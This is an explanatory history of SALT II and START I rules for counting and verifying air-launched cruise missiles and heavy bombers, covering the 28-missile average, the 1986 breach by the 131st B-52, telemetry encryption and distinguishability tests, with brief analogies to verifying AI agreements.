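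Under a further agreed statement, neither country would equip existing types of heavy bomber (the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev) for more than 20 long-range cruise missiles each during the treaty's term. According to Time, 20 was the most a B-52 could hold anyway. The limit might have mattered for the B-1B, the version of the B-1 that Reagan's government eventually deployed. Norris, Cochran and colleagues (1987), in *Nuclear weapons*, describe a design with room for 22 ALCMs, eight inside and 14 outside.

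The rules limited how many missiles a country's bombers were deemed to carry, not how many missiles it could build or keep in a depot. Huisken expected the United States to produce 3,400 ALCMs between 1980 and 1986. At 20 per aircraft, it would have needed 170 B-52s to carry them all at once.

### How the two sides reached 28

The dispute over loads concerned jumbo jets that the United States was only considering as cruise missile carriers, each with room for as many as 80 missiles, according to Time. If each jet counted as one bomber, the United States could multiply its missiles without using up more of the 1,320 places. The Soviet negotiators argued early in 1978 that a large carrier should count more than once, with every 20 missiles equal to one MIRVed system. An aircraft with 60 missiles would then take three places, and one with 80 would take four.

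The Soviet side kept to 20 cruise missiles per aircraft through the rest of the year. From July it also linked the issue to an American priority, a freeze on the number of warheads on each type of ballistic missile. Huisken reports that at the Geneva talks in December, the Soviet delegation still wanted 20 and the American delegation wanted 35. According to Time, Vance sought an average of about 30, which may have been a fallback.

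In January 1979 the Soviet leadership offered an average of 28 missiles per bomber, just above 27.5, the midpoint between 20 and 35. Brzezinski told Carter, "Obviously 28 is better than 27." His staff was somewhat concerned that the offer referred to the number of missiles "on one bomber", perhaps because this could be misread as a limit on each aircraft. The final text avoids this by multiplying 28 by the number of bombers.

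The United States accepted on 2 February, in the same message that conceded the point on conventional warheads. Huisken, writing before the message became public, placed the agreement in April. The Office of the Historian's copy shows that the Americans also accepted the cap of 20 cruise missiles on each existing heavy bomber. They refused to say that they had no plans to put more than 20 on any aircraft, which left open the option of using a jumbo jet to carry more.

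Huisken judged the result, on balance, a Soviet concession. The Americans got the freeze on ballistic missile warheads and the principle of averaging, and gave up only part of the difference between 20 and 35. A country using exactly 120 places could have had 2,400 missiles under the Soviet rule, 4,200 under the American rule, and 120 × 28 = 3,360 under the treaty.

### A worked tally

A B-52 equipped for 20 missiles and a new carrier equipped for 36 have a combined total of 56, or an average of 28, which is the most allowed. The two aircraft count as two toward the 1,320 ceiling.

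A carrier with more missiles needs more B-52s to bring the average down to the limit of 28. Each B-52 has 20 missiles, eight below the limit, so it takes four to offset a carrier with 60, which is 32 above. The table applies this calculation to a force of 120 bombers.

| Missiles on each new carrier | B-52s needed per carrier | New carriers | B-52s | Total missiles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 36 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,360 |
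| 60 | 4 | 24 | 96 | 3,360 |
| 80 | 6.5 | 16 | 104 | 3,360 |

Because each B-52 was capped at 20 missiles, a force of 120 B-52s alone would have been limited to 2,400. The average of 28 could therefore restrain a country only if it built a new type of carrier. The average also gave the United States a reason to keep its old bombers, since each B-52 in the ALCM force allowed eight more missiles on a larger aircraft.

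The maximum for 120 bombers was 3,360 cruise missiles, but a country with fewer MIRVed missiles could have more bombers and therefore more cruise missiles. With its 1978 forces, the United States had room for 274 ALCM bombers, which could have carried 5,480 missiles if all were B-52s, or 7,672 at the full average of 28 per bomber.

### The 131st bomber

By the end of 1986 most of that room was gone. Norris and colleagues list 550 American MIRVed ICBMs, the same number as in 1978, and 640 MIRVed SLBMs, up from 496. These 1,190 missiles left room for 130 ALCM bombers. Because the missile total was ten below its own limit of 1,200, the United States broke the treaty's combined ceiling with its 131st bomber conversion rather than its 121st.

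The load limits were far from binding. The 131st aircraft was equipped for 12 cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. Even at 20 missiles each, 131 B-52s would have counted as carrying 2,620, well below the permitted 3,668. The jumbo jets that the delegations had bargained over do not appear in Norris and colleagues' list of American bombers.

The ceilings had already affected American submarines. In June 1985 Reagan had the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* dismantled so that a new one, the *Alaska*, would not take the country past 1,200 MIRVed missiles. In May 1986, when the *Nevada* was about to begin sea trials, he ordered two more old Poseidon-class submarines retired. This kept the United States within the limits, though he gave cost as the reason. In the same statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), he announced that B-52 conversions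 would continue past the 130th without further retirements to compensate.

The United States could still have complied in November. Two more Poseidon submarines were due for an overhaul (Poindexter, 1986, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*). Each had 16 missile tubes, so retiring one would have made room for 16 bombers. Reagan's advisers instead unanimously recommended overhauling both and deploying the bomber.

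Under Article VI(5) of the treaty, a converted bomber counted from the moment it left the shop. Norris and colleagues report that the 131st left its hangar at Kelly Air Force Base in Texas on 12 November, so under this rule the breach occurred that day. The administration instead held that the bomber would count when it joined its unit, and it reached Carswell Air Force Base, also in Texas, on 28 November.

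In his memorandum, Poindexter admitted that the choice of date was "somewhat arbitrary" and recommended acting before NATO ministers met in December. Earlier that month, officials had told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that a visit by British prime minister Margaret Thatcher had pushed the date back from November to December. The rule in Article VI was precise, but it prevented none of this because nobody had the authority to enforce it.

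### The reasons each side gave

Reagan justified the decision mainly by citing Soviet violations. He said the Soviet Union had deployed a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, when SALT II allowed only one, and was still encrypting its missile test data. He also cited a radar at Krasnoyarsk, which he said broke a separate treaty on missile defence. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227* (1986), secret at the time, gives the same reasons.

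It is less clear whether the Soviet Union had also exceeded a numerical ceiling. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration had not accused it of deploying more weapons than the treaty permitted. But a Defense Department paper attached to Poindexter's memorandum makes that accusation in one line, without figures. An aide to Senator Dale Bumpers, who opposed the decision, told the newspaper that the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to comply with the treaty, compared with 48 by the United States.

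Reagan also attacked the treaty's ceilings. They permitted 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600, and 1,200 MIRVed missile launchers when the two countries had about 1,050 and 750. These figures agree with the 1979 data and support his complaint that the treaty left room for a build-up. He added that SALT II limited launchers and not warheads, and that Soviet ballistic missile warheads had grown from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 since the signing. The criticism was only partly fair, because Article IV froze the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM. But a country could still add warheads by replacing single-warhead missiles with MIRVed ones, up to the permitted number of launchers.

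The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called the breach a "major mistake", the Los Angeles Times reported. He said it contradicted the logic of his October talks with Reagan in Reykjavik and later American statements that the United States remained committed to negotiations. Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands also criticised the decision. Senator Sam Nunn, who usually supported the Pentagon, argued that abandoning the limits would help the Soviet Union more because it could produce additional missiles sooner. On 5 December the Soviet government said the American action gave it "all grounds to regard itself free from its commitments", but that it would observe them for the time being.

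## How a missile or bomber was assigned to a counted type

The ceilings could work only if both governments agreed which cruise missiles were long-range and which bombers carried them. SALT II mostly classified both by type. If one missile could fly more than 600 kilometres, every missile of its type counted as long-range. If one bomber could carry such missiles, every bomber of its type counted as a carrier unless satellites could detect a difference between them. The rules worked fairly well for bombers, which are large and stand in the open, but badly for missile range, which neither country could observe reliably.

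### The 600-kilometre rule

The details are in the agreed statements and common understandings attached to the treaty, which the American Presidency Project prints with the main text. Under one of them, any cruise missile that had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test counted as long-range. Its owner could not argue afterwards that the missile would carry less fuel in service. (An AI agreement could similarly let a test result decide how a model is classed.)

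The treaty covered missiles "capable of" a range above 600 kilometres, so a missile that had never flown more than 500 kilometres in tests still counted if it could fly more than 600.

For range, the delegations adopted essentially the Soviet method from the 1978 dispute. A missile's range was the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the ground beneath its path. The treaty does not define "standard design mode", but the phrase presumably excluded unusual flights, such as one with extra fuel in place of the warhead.

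Under this definition, range depended on the missile alone and not on the route an air force planned for it. That made range simpler to define but no easier to observe. Two years before the treaty, Perry (1977), an analyst at the Rand Corporation, concluded in *The Faces of Verification* that no feasible inspection could credibly establish how far a cruise missile could fly. Perry pointed out that the fuel for a longer range needed only 15 or 20 centimetres of extra fuselage, which is about 3% of the length of a 20-foot missile, and cited a trade magazine's description of how to turn a 650-mile missile into one with a range of 1,300 nautical miles.

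Flight tests were of limited help in verifying a cruise missile's range because, unlike a ballistic missile, a cruise missile does not need a test near full range before an air force can rely on it. A country could limit its tests to 550 kilometres and still have a long-range weapon it trusted. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper from a research centre at Ohio State University, was optimistic about monitoring in general but called the range of cruise missiles unverifiable. It did not treat this as a problem because it put the Soviet Union about ten years behind in cruise missiles. That was a reason for the United States to accept the rule in 1979, but the reason would have weakened as Soviet engineers caught up.

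Perry thought a complete ban would be easier to check than a range limit, if governments accepted the absence of tests and training as evidence of compliance. Any cruise missile flight would be suspicious under a ban, whereas monitors of SALT II's range limit had to work out how much farther the missile could have flown.

### The type rule

SALT II treated every cruise missile of a type as capable of a range over 600 kilometres if any one of them was, so no one had to measure each missile. A shorter-range version was exempt only if observers could tell it apart by "externally observable design features". The country that built it had to make it look different, or it counted as long-range.

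The treaty never specified how different two cruise missiles had to be to count as different types. For ICBMs, it defined a new type as one that differed from existing missiles by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the payload), or that had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. The fuselage extension that Perry described could at least double a cruise missile's range, but the change in length would have been within 5%, too small to create a new type under the ICBM rules.

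The type rule only partly solved this problem. If American analysts saw one Soviet missile fly 1,000 kilometres, they could count every missile that looked like it, but until they saw such a flight, they had no agreed way to show that the type was long-range.

The same approach worked better with MIRVs, because testing was harder to avoid. Perry called the ability of national technical means to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar single-warhead one "nonexistent". The treaty therefore counted every missile of a type as MIRVed if that type had flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, even if it had also flown with one. Four Soviet missile types had been tested both ways, including the SS-18 and SS-19, two of the most powerful Soviet ICBMs. The treaty also counted every launcher of a type developed and tested for MIRVed missiles, whatever missile it held.

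Launchers that looked alike could still be hard to classify. The delegations disagreed over whether the Soviet missile silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk were of one type or two. In January 1978 Brzezinski told the American delegation that it could settle the matter if both sides agreed never again to put MIRVed and single-warhead missiles in launchers that looked the same. The final treaty includes a similar rule for new and rebuilt launchers. It also counts all the ICBM launchers at the two sites toward the MIRV ceilings.

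### Which aircraft were bombers

An agreed statement defined bombers as aircraft "of types initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles". The word "initially" matters because Article VIII barred both countries from converting other aircraft to carry long-range cruise missiles. The United States could not have bought used airliners and converted them into missile carriers, but it could apparently have built a new carrier based on an airliner, since it would have been built to carry weapons from the start.

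The treaty names four existing types of aircraft as heavy bombers. It also records the American names for the Tupolev-95 and the Myasishchev, the Bear and the Bison, to prevent disputes over which aircraft it meant. Any type equipped for long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles also counted as a heavy bomber, whatever its size. So did future types that could perform a heavy bomber's mission as well as the named ones or better. The treaty gives no measure of range or payload for these future types and leaves the criteria to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body of the two governments.

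Each country could equip up to 16 aircraft, not necessarily all bombers, to test long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles without those aircraft counting toward the main ceiling. The 16 could include aircraft other than heavy bombers that had already tested long-range cruise missiles before 7 March 1979, which would have covered any Backfire used in the tests that American officials disclosed that February. Such aircraft could continue testing for six months after the treaty took effect, but after that they needed visible features that distinguished them from ordinary aircraft of the same model.

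### The two tests for aircraft

Under a strict type rule, one B-52 equipped for cruise missiles would have made every B-52 count as a cruise missile carrier, and a tanker built on a bomber's airframe would have counted as a bomber. The Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II(3) makes exceptions to the rule using two different tests.

The stricter test requires a functionally related observable difference, or FROD, a visible feature that indicates whether an aircraft can perform the restricted mission. National technical means must be able to verify it. An aircraft with no bomb bay and nowhere to mount a missile would probably pass. The weaker test requires only an externally observable difference, meaning any visible feature that distinguishes one version from the other.

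| Type of aircraft | Needed to stay out of the heavy bomber total | Needed to stay out of the ALCM bomber total |
|---|---|---|
| B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95, Myasishchev | FROD | Externally observable difference |
| Any other type | FROD | FROD |

An externally observable difference is weaker evidence than a functionally related observable difference (FROD) because it does not affect what the aircraft can do. Suppose an air force puts a fairing on each bomber it converts to carry cruise missiles. Satellite photographs would show which bombers have fairings, but not whether the others can carry missiles, because the air force could convert a bomber in a hangar and leave the fairing off. Cheating is harder with a FROD, because giving the aircraft the forbidden ability would require changing the feature that observers are watching. The same distinction would matter for data centres if an agreement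 exempted those that looked different.

The American government at first wanted to apply the stricter test more widely. In his instructions of January 1978, Brzezinski proposed a counting rule that used FRODs to distinguish both heavy bombers from their variants and ALCM carriers from other aircraft. He also envisaged "cooperative measures", steps an aircraft's owner would take to make it easier to verify from outside. The treaty allows such measures but does not require any.

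The weaker test for existing bombers was probably a practical concession. A B-52 built to drop bombs has much the same airframe as one that launches cruise missiles, so it would have been hard to find a visible feature proving that it could not launch them. The risk was also limited, because a B-52 that passed the weaker test still counted toward the overall limit on missile launchers and bombers, though not toward the 1,320 ceiling.

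The rule was stricter for a bomber that had already been converted. A common understanding to Article VI requires procedures for removing bombers from the count to rest on functionally related differences. Read literally, this allowed an air force to keep unconverted B-52s out of the ALCM total by putting a fairing on the converted ones, but not to remove a converted B-52 from the total by taking off its fairing.

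### How the tests applied to particular aircraft

The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that served as tankers. They belonged to one of the named bomber types, so without an exception they would all have counted toward the Soviet ceiling. The Soviet government promised to give them FRODs showing that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission, but the treaty does not say what the modification would be. The government had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the change. That period never formally began because the treaty never took effect.

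The negotiators exempted by name the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft developed from the Tupolev-95 bomber. An agreed statement declares it a different type "in its current configuration", to which the visible-difference test does not apply. The Soviet Union could keep improving it for hunting submarines. A further clause says that the exemption sets no precedent for classing future aircraft as heavy bombers or for applying the test to them, so neither country could cite the Tupolev-142 to exempt another large patrol aircraft without visible proof. The United States had attached a similar reservation to its concession on conventional warheads.

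To meet the weaker test, the US Air Force gave each B-52G it converted for cruise missiles a pair of "strakelets", curved fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter from Congress's audit agency to the Secretary of Defense, confirms that the United States chose them as the observable difference for SALT II. Under plans revised in October 1981, the Air Force would convert 105 B-52Gs and keep another 67 as ordinary bombers. Without a visible difference, all 172 would have counted as cruise missile carriers as soon as the first one did.

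As well as serving as a visible marker, the strakelets held enlarged air inlets that cooled the aircraft's systems, including those supporting the cruise missiles. They therefore had some connection with the mission, but their absence did not prove that a B-52G could not launch cruise missiles.

GAO puts the cost of strakelets for the B-52H, a later model, at $35 million for 96 aircraft, or about $365,000 each. It gives no cost for the B-52G, but at the same rate, strakelets for 105 B-52Gs would have cost about $38 million. This is only a rough estimate because the B-52H did not need the extra cooling.

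GAO doubted that the B-52H needed strakelets, because its larger turbofan engines already distinguished it from other B-52s and the Air Force planned to convert every B-52H. The Soviet Union had recognised the engine difference in the negotiations. But GAO's savings were spread over an installation schedule running from 1983 to 1990, and during that time converted and unconverted B-52Hs would have had the same engines. Under the type rule, the first conversion would have made all 96 B-52Hs count as cruise missile carriers.

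A special marking, a cheaper option that GAO mentioned, would have closed the gap. The treaty's wording seems to permit this for existing heavy bombers. Cruise missiles had to differ in their "design features", but these bombers needed only "externally observable differences", which could include a painted marking.

### National technical means and concealment

In Article XV, each country promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The article does not list the means it protects. Perry traces the phrase "national technical means" to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and says the Soviets contributed the word "technical". In 1970 Soviet negotiators said they distinguished permissible means from espionage, and informally gave flights by the American U-2 spy plane as an example of espionage. Neither government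 ever wrote the distinction down. Perry worried that the Soviet Union might later declare some American sensor to be espionage and claim the right to interfere with it.

According to the Mershon Center, American photographic satellites could make out objects between six inches and a foot across from 100 miles up. Infrared cameras worked at night and radar through cloud. Ground stations, ships and aircraft tracked missile tests, and other satellites picked up the radio signals that missiles sent to their engineers.

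These sensors were suited to counting bombers. The Mershon Center notes that Soviet aircraft had always carried cruise missiles on the outside, where satellites could photograph them. Moving the missiles inside would probably have meant flying each bomber to a central plant and changing its bomb bay doors, and American analysts expected to notice both.

The ban on concealment had a large exception. It did not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a country that already converted its bombers indoors could continue to do so. The 1972 agreements contained the same exception, and Perry reports an American perception that the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of it. SALT II kept the exception but prohibited both countries from covering ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification, and from hiding which missile belonged with which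 launcher during tests.

### The dispute over test data

During a test flight, a missile transmits data on its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. A rival with the right receivers can record it. The Mershon Center gives the example of fuel flow, which analysts could use to help calculate a ballistic missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight. If the telemetry were encrypted, the rival could not read it.

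During the negotiations, the Soviet Union encrypted some of the telemetry from its missile tests. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* suggested that this might have been meant to keep the United States from fully monitoring the tests. It assumed that Vance had told Gromyko that existing agreements implicitly prohibited the practice, and had insisted on a ban in the new treaty. Vance did raise the matter in Geneva in December 1978. He reported to Carter that he had privately read out part of his instructions on encryption, that Gromyko "did not contradict", and that Gromyko would recommend the modified treaty language to the Soviet leadership.

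A common understanding to Article XV lets each country transmit telemetry however it likes, including in encrypted form, but neither may deliberately deny the other telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty.

This wording allowed encryption of data unrelated to the limits, such as the details of a warhead's fuse, but required relevant data to stay open. But a country that could not read an encrypted signal could not easily show that the signal contained relevant data. The sender knew what it contained and had a motive to call it irrelevant. The treaty did not name an arbiter or list the measurements that had to stay open. So when American officials later complained about Soviet encryption, they were arguing about a standard that each government could interpret for itself.

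The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that ambiguities in the earlier agreements were not accidental, because they tended to protect weapons that the Soviet Union was developing or about to test. After reviewing the negotiating record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) that the delegations had left some SALT II provisions imprecise because both countries wanted to keep their weapons programmes flexible.

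### The data base and the Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments were to update the agreed data base at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission by reporting changes in ten categories, including heavy bombers and heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. They were also to report at least twice a year on the weapons they had dismantled or otherwise removed from the count.

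The data base held only national totals, without serial numbers or locations, so nobody could use it to check a particular aircraft. It was useful mainly for exposing disagreements about classification. If the Soviet Union had reported no ALCM bombers but American satellites had photographed ten aircraft with long-range missiles under their wings, the two governments would have had a specific discrepancy to discuss. The cause might have been a violation or a difference in how the two sides classified the aircraft.

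The Commission was the place for that discussion. The two governments had created it in December 1972 to carry out their first arms agreements. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described how it worked. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it wanted. By September 1979 the Commission was in its sixteenth session. It dealt with suspected violations and with technical procedures, such as how to dismantle a launcher. American suspicions began with an intelligence finding, which officials studied before taking it to the Soviet side.

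The Commission's proceedings were private, and neither country could publish them unless both commissioners agreed. Buchheim acknowledged that this conflicted with the American preference for openness, but thought it had made the exchanges more candid and contributed substantially to the Commission's success. The executive branch told the relevant congressional committees about any specific understandings that resulted.

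Under SALT II, the Commission would also have agreed on the criteria for future heavy bombers, received notifications of new bomber types and worked out how to remove aircraft from the count. It could also have considered "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about an unfamiliar fairing without accusing the other side of cheating. But the Commission had no inspectors, governments could choose whether to give it information to build confidence in compliance, and it could not impose a ruling on either side.

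There is some evidence that discussion alone could change behaviour. The Select Committee on Intelligence found that Soviet concealment expanded under SALT I, then stopped expanding after the United States pursued the issue vigorously in the Commission. The existing concealment continued, and the committee expected nearly all of it to persist under SALT II.

A government that complained about a violation also had to reveal something about how it had detected it. Perry notes that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had openly asked whether exposing a violation was always worth the loss of an intelligence method. Disclosing an intercepted signal might do far more damage to intelligence collection than showing a clear photograph of a bomber, because the other country could then change how it transmitted.

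### What the monitoring could miss

The Select Committee on Intelligence judged that the United States could monitor most of SALT II's counting provisions with "high or high-moderate confidence" if Soviet practices did not change. It had high to moderate confidence that the United States could monitor most limits on what weapons could do. It had low confidence for some provisions, which its public findings do not name.

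Satellites could not photograph cruise missiles inside a hangar or a closed depot, or determine a missile's range. American estimates had been wrong even for much larger weapons. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union fitted the SS-19 into silos that had been built for a much smaller missile and only slightly enlarged, and its SS-N-8 submarine missile flew farther than American analysts had expected.

The Mershon Center argued that monitoring only had to make timely discovery likely enough to deter violations that mattered. It cautiously estimated that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy 100 extra ICBMs of an existing type. It thought an entirely new weapon would be much harder to hide, because its development, testing, production and deployment would all have to go unnoticed. If the United States had an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about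 6%.

That calculation assumes that the chances of hiding each stage are independent, but a government that hid the first stage well would probably be good at hiding the next. The calculation also fits a new bomber much better than a cruise missile with a longer fuel tank, which could be built in the same factory as the old version and go through the same short flight tests.

The Select Committee thought it more useful to compare SALT II with having no treaty. Without it, the Soviet Union would have been free to conceal whatever it liked, and the committee concluded that the treaty as a whole made Soviet forces easier to monitor. Perry wanted to go further and let each side fly reconnaissance aircraft freely over the other's territory. He thought such flights might become the only feasible way to check limits on many of the newer weapons. The aircraft would have had a closer view of bombers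 and missile sites, but by his own reasoning they could not have shown how far a cruise missile would fly.

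## How later treaties separated nuclear from conventional cruise missiles

START I, the 1991 treaty that followed SALT II, was the first American-Soviet agreement to treat nuclear and conventional ALCMs differently. It exempted conventional missiles only if their type was first tested after 1988 and their owner could show that they differed from nuclear ones. To verify this, the two governments accepted inspections, exhibitions of weapons and rules about which missiles could be kept at which bases, none of which SALT II had. They could not agree on a way to check sea-launched missiles and left them out of the treaty.

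### The INF Treaty's ban by range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Reagan's government thus agreed to treat nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles alike, a rule that Carter's officials had tried to confine to aircraft.

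A complete ban is easier to check than a limit on nuclear versions. Any missile of a banned type is a violation, so inspectors don't have to open the nose to see what is inside. But the INF Treaty's ban also ruled out conventional weapons that an army might have wanted. The Heritage Foundation's *More Tasks for U.S. Cruise Missiles* argued that conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges above the INF limit should stay legal, and that the United States should sign nothing that prevented the full use of cruise missile technology for long-range conventional attack.

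The INF Treaty also extended verification beyond the satellites that SALT II had relied on. For the first time, the Soviet Union let American inspectors examine missiles on its territory, a precedent that START I built on.

### START I's two kinds of cruise missile

The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* is dated 31 July 1991 and took effect on 5 December 1994. Each side then had seven years to reduce its forces to no more than 1,600 deployed ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 6,000 warheads attributed to them. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* explains that a "warhead" here was a unit of account, not a physical object. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271.

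START I defined the missiles in stages. An ALCM was an air-to-surface cruise missile of a type flight-tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, American negotiators chose that date to exclude the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that had flown from an aircraft in earlier tests. A long-range ALCM was one with a range of more than 600 kilometres, measured as in SALT II. The treaty classed a long-range ALCM as nuclear if it was "nuclear-armed" and as non-nuclear otherwise.

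Those last two definitions gave an observer nothing to look for. The practical test was in Article III(9)(f), which worked by date and design:

- If a long-range ALCM of a given type first flew from a heavy bomber on or before 31 December 1988, every missile of that type counted as nuclear, including any with a conventional warhead.
- If the type first flew from a heavy bomber after that date, it was exempt, provided that it was non-nuclear and "distinguishable" from nuclear ALCMs.
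- If a later conventional type was not distinguishable, it counted as nuclear.

The American analysis gives the example of Tacit Rainbow, a pilotless weapon for attacking radars that the United States cancelled. It was much like the "radar harassment vehicle" that the Pentagon had tried to protect in 1978. Tacit Rainbow first flew from a heavy bomber after the cut-off date, so it would have been exempt if the United States had notified the Soviet Union of features that set it apart.

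The cut-off date was presumably meant to stop either country from relabelling missiles it already had. Designers could build a difference into a new conventional missile from the start, but an old nuclear missile with a new warhead would look much the same as before. The owner also had to show that a missile was conventional, since any missile whose status was unclear counted as nuclear. An AI agreement could similarly count all existing chips and exempt only later designs with a difference that inspectors could confirm.

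### What conventional missiles gained

START I removed several restrictions that SALT II had placed on conventional weapons. Its ban on long-range ALCMs with several warheads covered only nuclear ones, as Carter's advisers had wanted in SALT II. It also barred aircraft not built as bombers from carrying long-range nuclear ALCMs, but did not bar them from carrying exempt conventional ones. SALT II would have kept fighters from carrying either kind.

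START I classified a bomber as heavy if its range exceeded 8,000 kilometres or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs. Equipping a bomber for exempt conventional missiles no longer made it a heavy bomber.

This partly reopened the loophole that had worried the State Department in 1978. The Backfire again fell outside the treaty, in return for a political declaration in which the Soviet Union promised not to give the aircraft intercontinental range, by in-flight refuelling or any other means, and to keep no more than 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy. It could apparently have armed Backfires with a new, distinguishable conventional missile without making them count. START I defined an air base as one for heavy bombers or for aircraft converted from them, so American inspectors had no routine right to visit a Backfire base to check which missiles were there. At the exhibitions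 described below, they would have seen how the new missile differed from a nuclear one, but the difference did not have to be visible to a satellite.

### What made a missile or bomber distinguishable

The treaty defined "distinguishable" as different on the basis of "the totality of functional and external differences". Those differences had to be visible by national technical means or, if the inspecting country thought such observations might be inconclusive, during an inspection. According to the American analysis of the definitions, this required a functional difference in every case. If that difference was hidden inside the missile or aircraft, the owner had to add an external one as well.

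A painted marking might have been enough to keep a B-52 out of SALT II's ALCM total, but a marking alone would have failed under START I because it has no connection with what the aircraft can do. START I was more lenient about how a feature could be verified. An inspector standing under a bomber could confirm one that no satellite could resolve, whereas SALT II's FRODs had to be verifiable from outside.

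The owner chose the distinguishing features. The American government thought the owner was implicitly obliged to choose meaningful ones. A dissatisfied country could complain to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the successor to SALT II's consultative body, but the treaty did not give the Commission power to impose an answer.

An argument over the fittings that hold missiles to an aircraft showed how hard it could be to find a visible feature that identified bombers equipped for nuclear cruise missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes American bombers as having "universal attachment joints", which could hold several kinds of weapon, so a joint did not show whether a bomber was equipped for nuclear cruise missiles. According to the Soviet side, each Soviet joint fitted only one weapon, so the joint was good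 evidence of how a Soviet bomber was equipped. The two governments listed the dimensions of the joints in the treaty's data base, but the United States formally stated that these should not be used to tell its bombers apart.

Soviet negotiators concluded from this that if the United States tested a conventional missile from its new stealth bomber, the B-2, using universal joints, it might gain the ability to launch nuclear missiles from the B-2 without ever testing one. The treaty did not treat a bomber as an ALCM carrier until a long-range nuclear ALCM had flown from an aircraft of the same type. In July 1991 the Soviet side raised this concern about a planned American weapon, the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile. The American delegation replied that the missile was conventional and short-range and had nothing to do with the treaty. It also gave a politically binding statement that the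 United States had no plans to equip deployed B-2s for long-range nuclear ALCMs before testing one from a B-2. Because that assurance concerned plans, inspectors could do little to confirm it.

### Exhibitions, inspections and separate bases

START I required each country to exhibit its long-range nuclear ALCMs so that the other's inspectors could confirm that each type and variant matched the technical data supplied. Each country also had to show how any exempt conventional missile differed from the nuclear ones. Similar exhibitions covered each variant of heavy bomber. A separate agreement allowed many of these exhibitions to take place before the treaty entered into force, with teams of no more than 15 inspectors.

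Once inspectors knew what to look for, they could visit declared facilities to check numbers and types against the data base. Each country could also choose one of the other's air bases and ask for all the heavy bombers there to be moved into the open, where its satellites could see them. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. A country could make seven such requests a year, including those for mobile missile launchers, and could not name the same air base more than twice.

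Rules about location made these visits more useful. Article V(22) prohibited keeping long-range nuclear ALCMs at bases for other kinds of heavy bomber, and another provision required the missiles' storage areas to be at least 100 kilometres from such bases. Article V(23) required separate bases for bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, bombers equipped only for other nuclear weapons, and bombers equipped only for conventional weapons.

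A single missile of a nuclear type at a conventional bomber base was a violation, so inspectors did not have to work out how many were too many. They could identify the type from the missile's design, even if they never learned what warhead it carried.

The treaty was stricter still about bombers converted to conventional use. These did not count toward the limits of 1,600 and 6,000, but each country could have a combined total of no more than 75 converted bombers, training bombers, and tankers and other aircraft based on heavy bombers. A country could convert only types that had been in service for more than ten years, and it could not reverse the conversion.

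START I did not limit how many ALCMs a country could build or own. A country had to keep its nuclear ALCMs in permitted places and declare the bombers equipped to carry them. Permanent monitors could watch the gates only of certain factories that made ballistic missiles for mobile launchers, not those that made ALCMs.

### How many warheads a bomber counted for

START I, like SALT II, counted air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) by the bombers that carried them. Negotiators disagreed over whether to count each bomber at a flat rate or by its actual equipment, and they compromised. Each country could count a fixed number of ALCM bombers at a discounted rate. Each additional bomber counted at the largest load for which any bomber of the same type and variant was equipped.

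| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warheads attributed to each ALCM bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Bombers that could count at this rate | 150 | 180 |
| Most long-range nuclear ALCMs allowed per bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Missiles that could go uncounted at this rate | 1,500 | 1,440 |

The last row is the gap between the permitted and attributed loads, multiplied by the number of bombers: 150 × (20 − 10) for the United States and 180 × (16 − 8) for the Soviet Union. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* gives the same totals and calls them roughly comparable. The attributed numbers differed because Soviet bombers carried fewer missiles.

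For a larger American force of n bombers, each with a maximum load of L, the total was:

attributed warheads = 1,500 + L × (n − 150)

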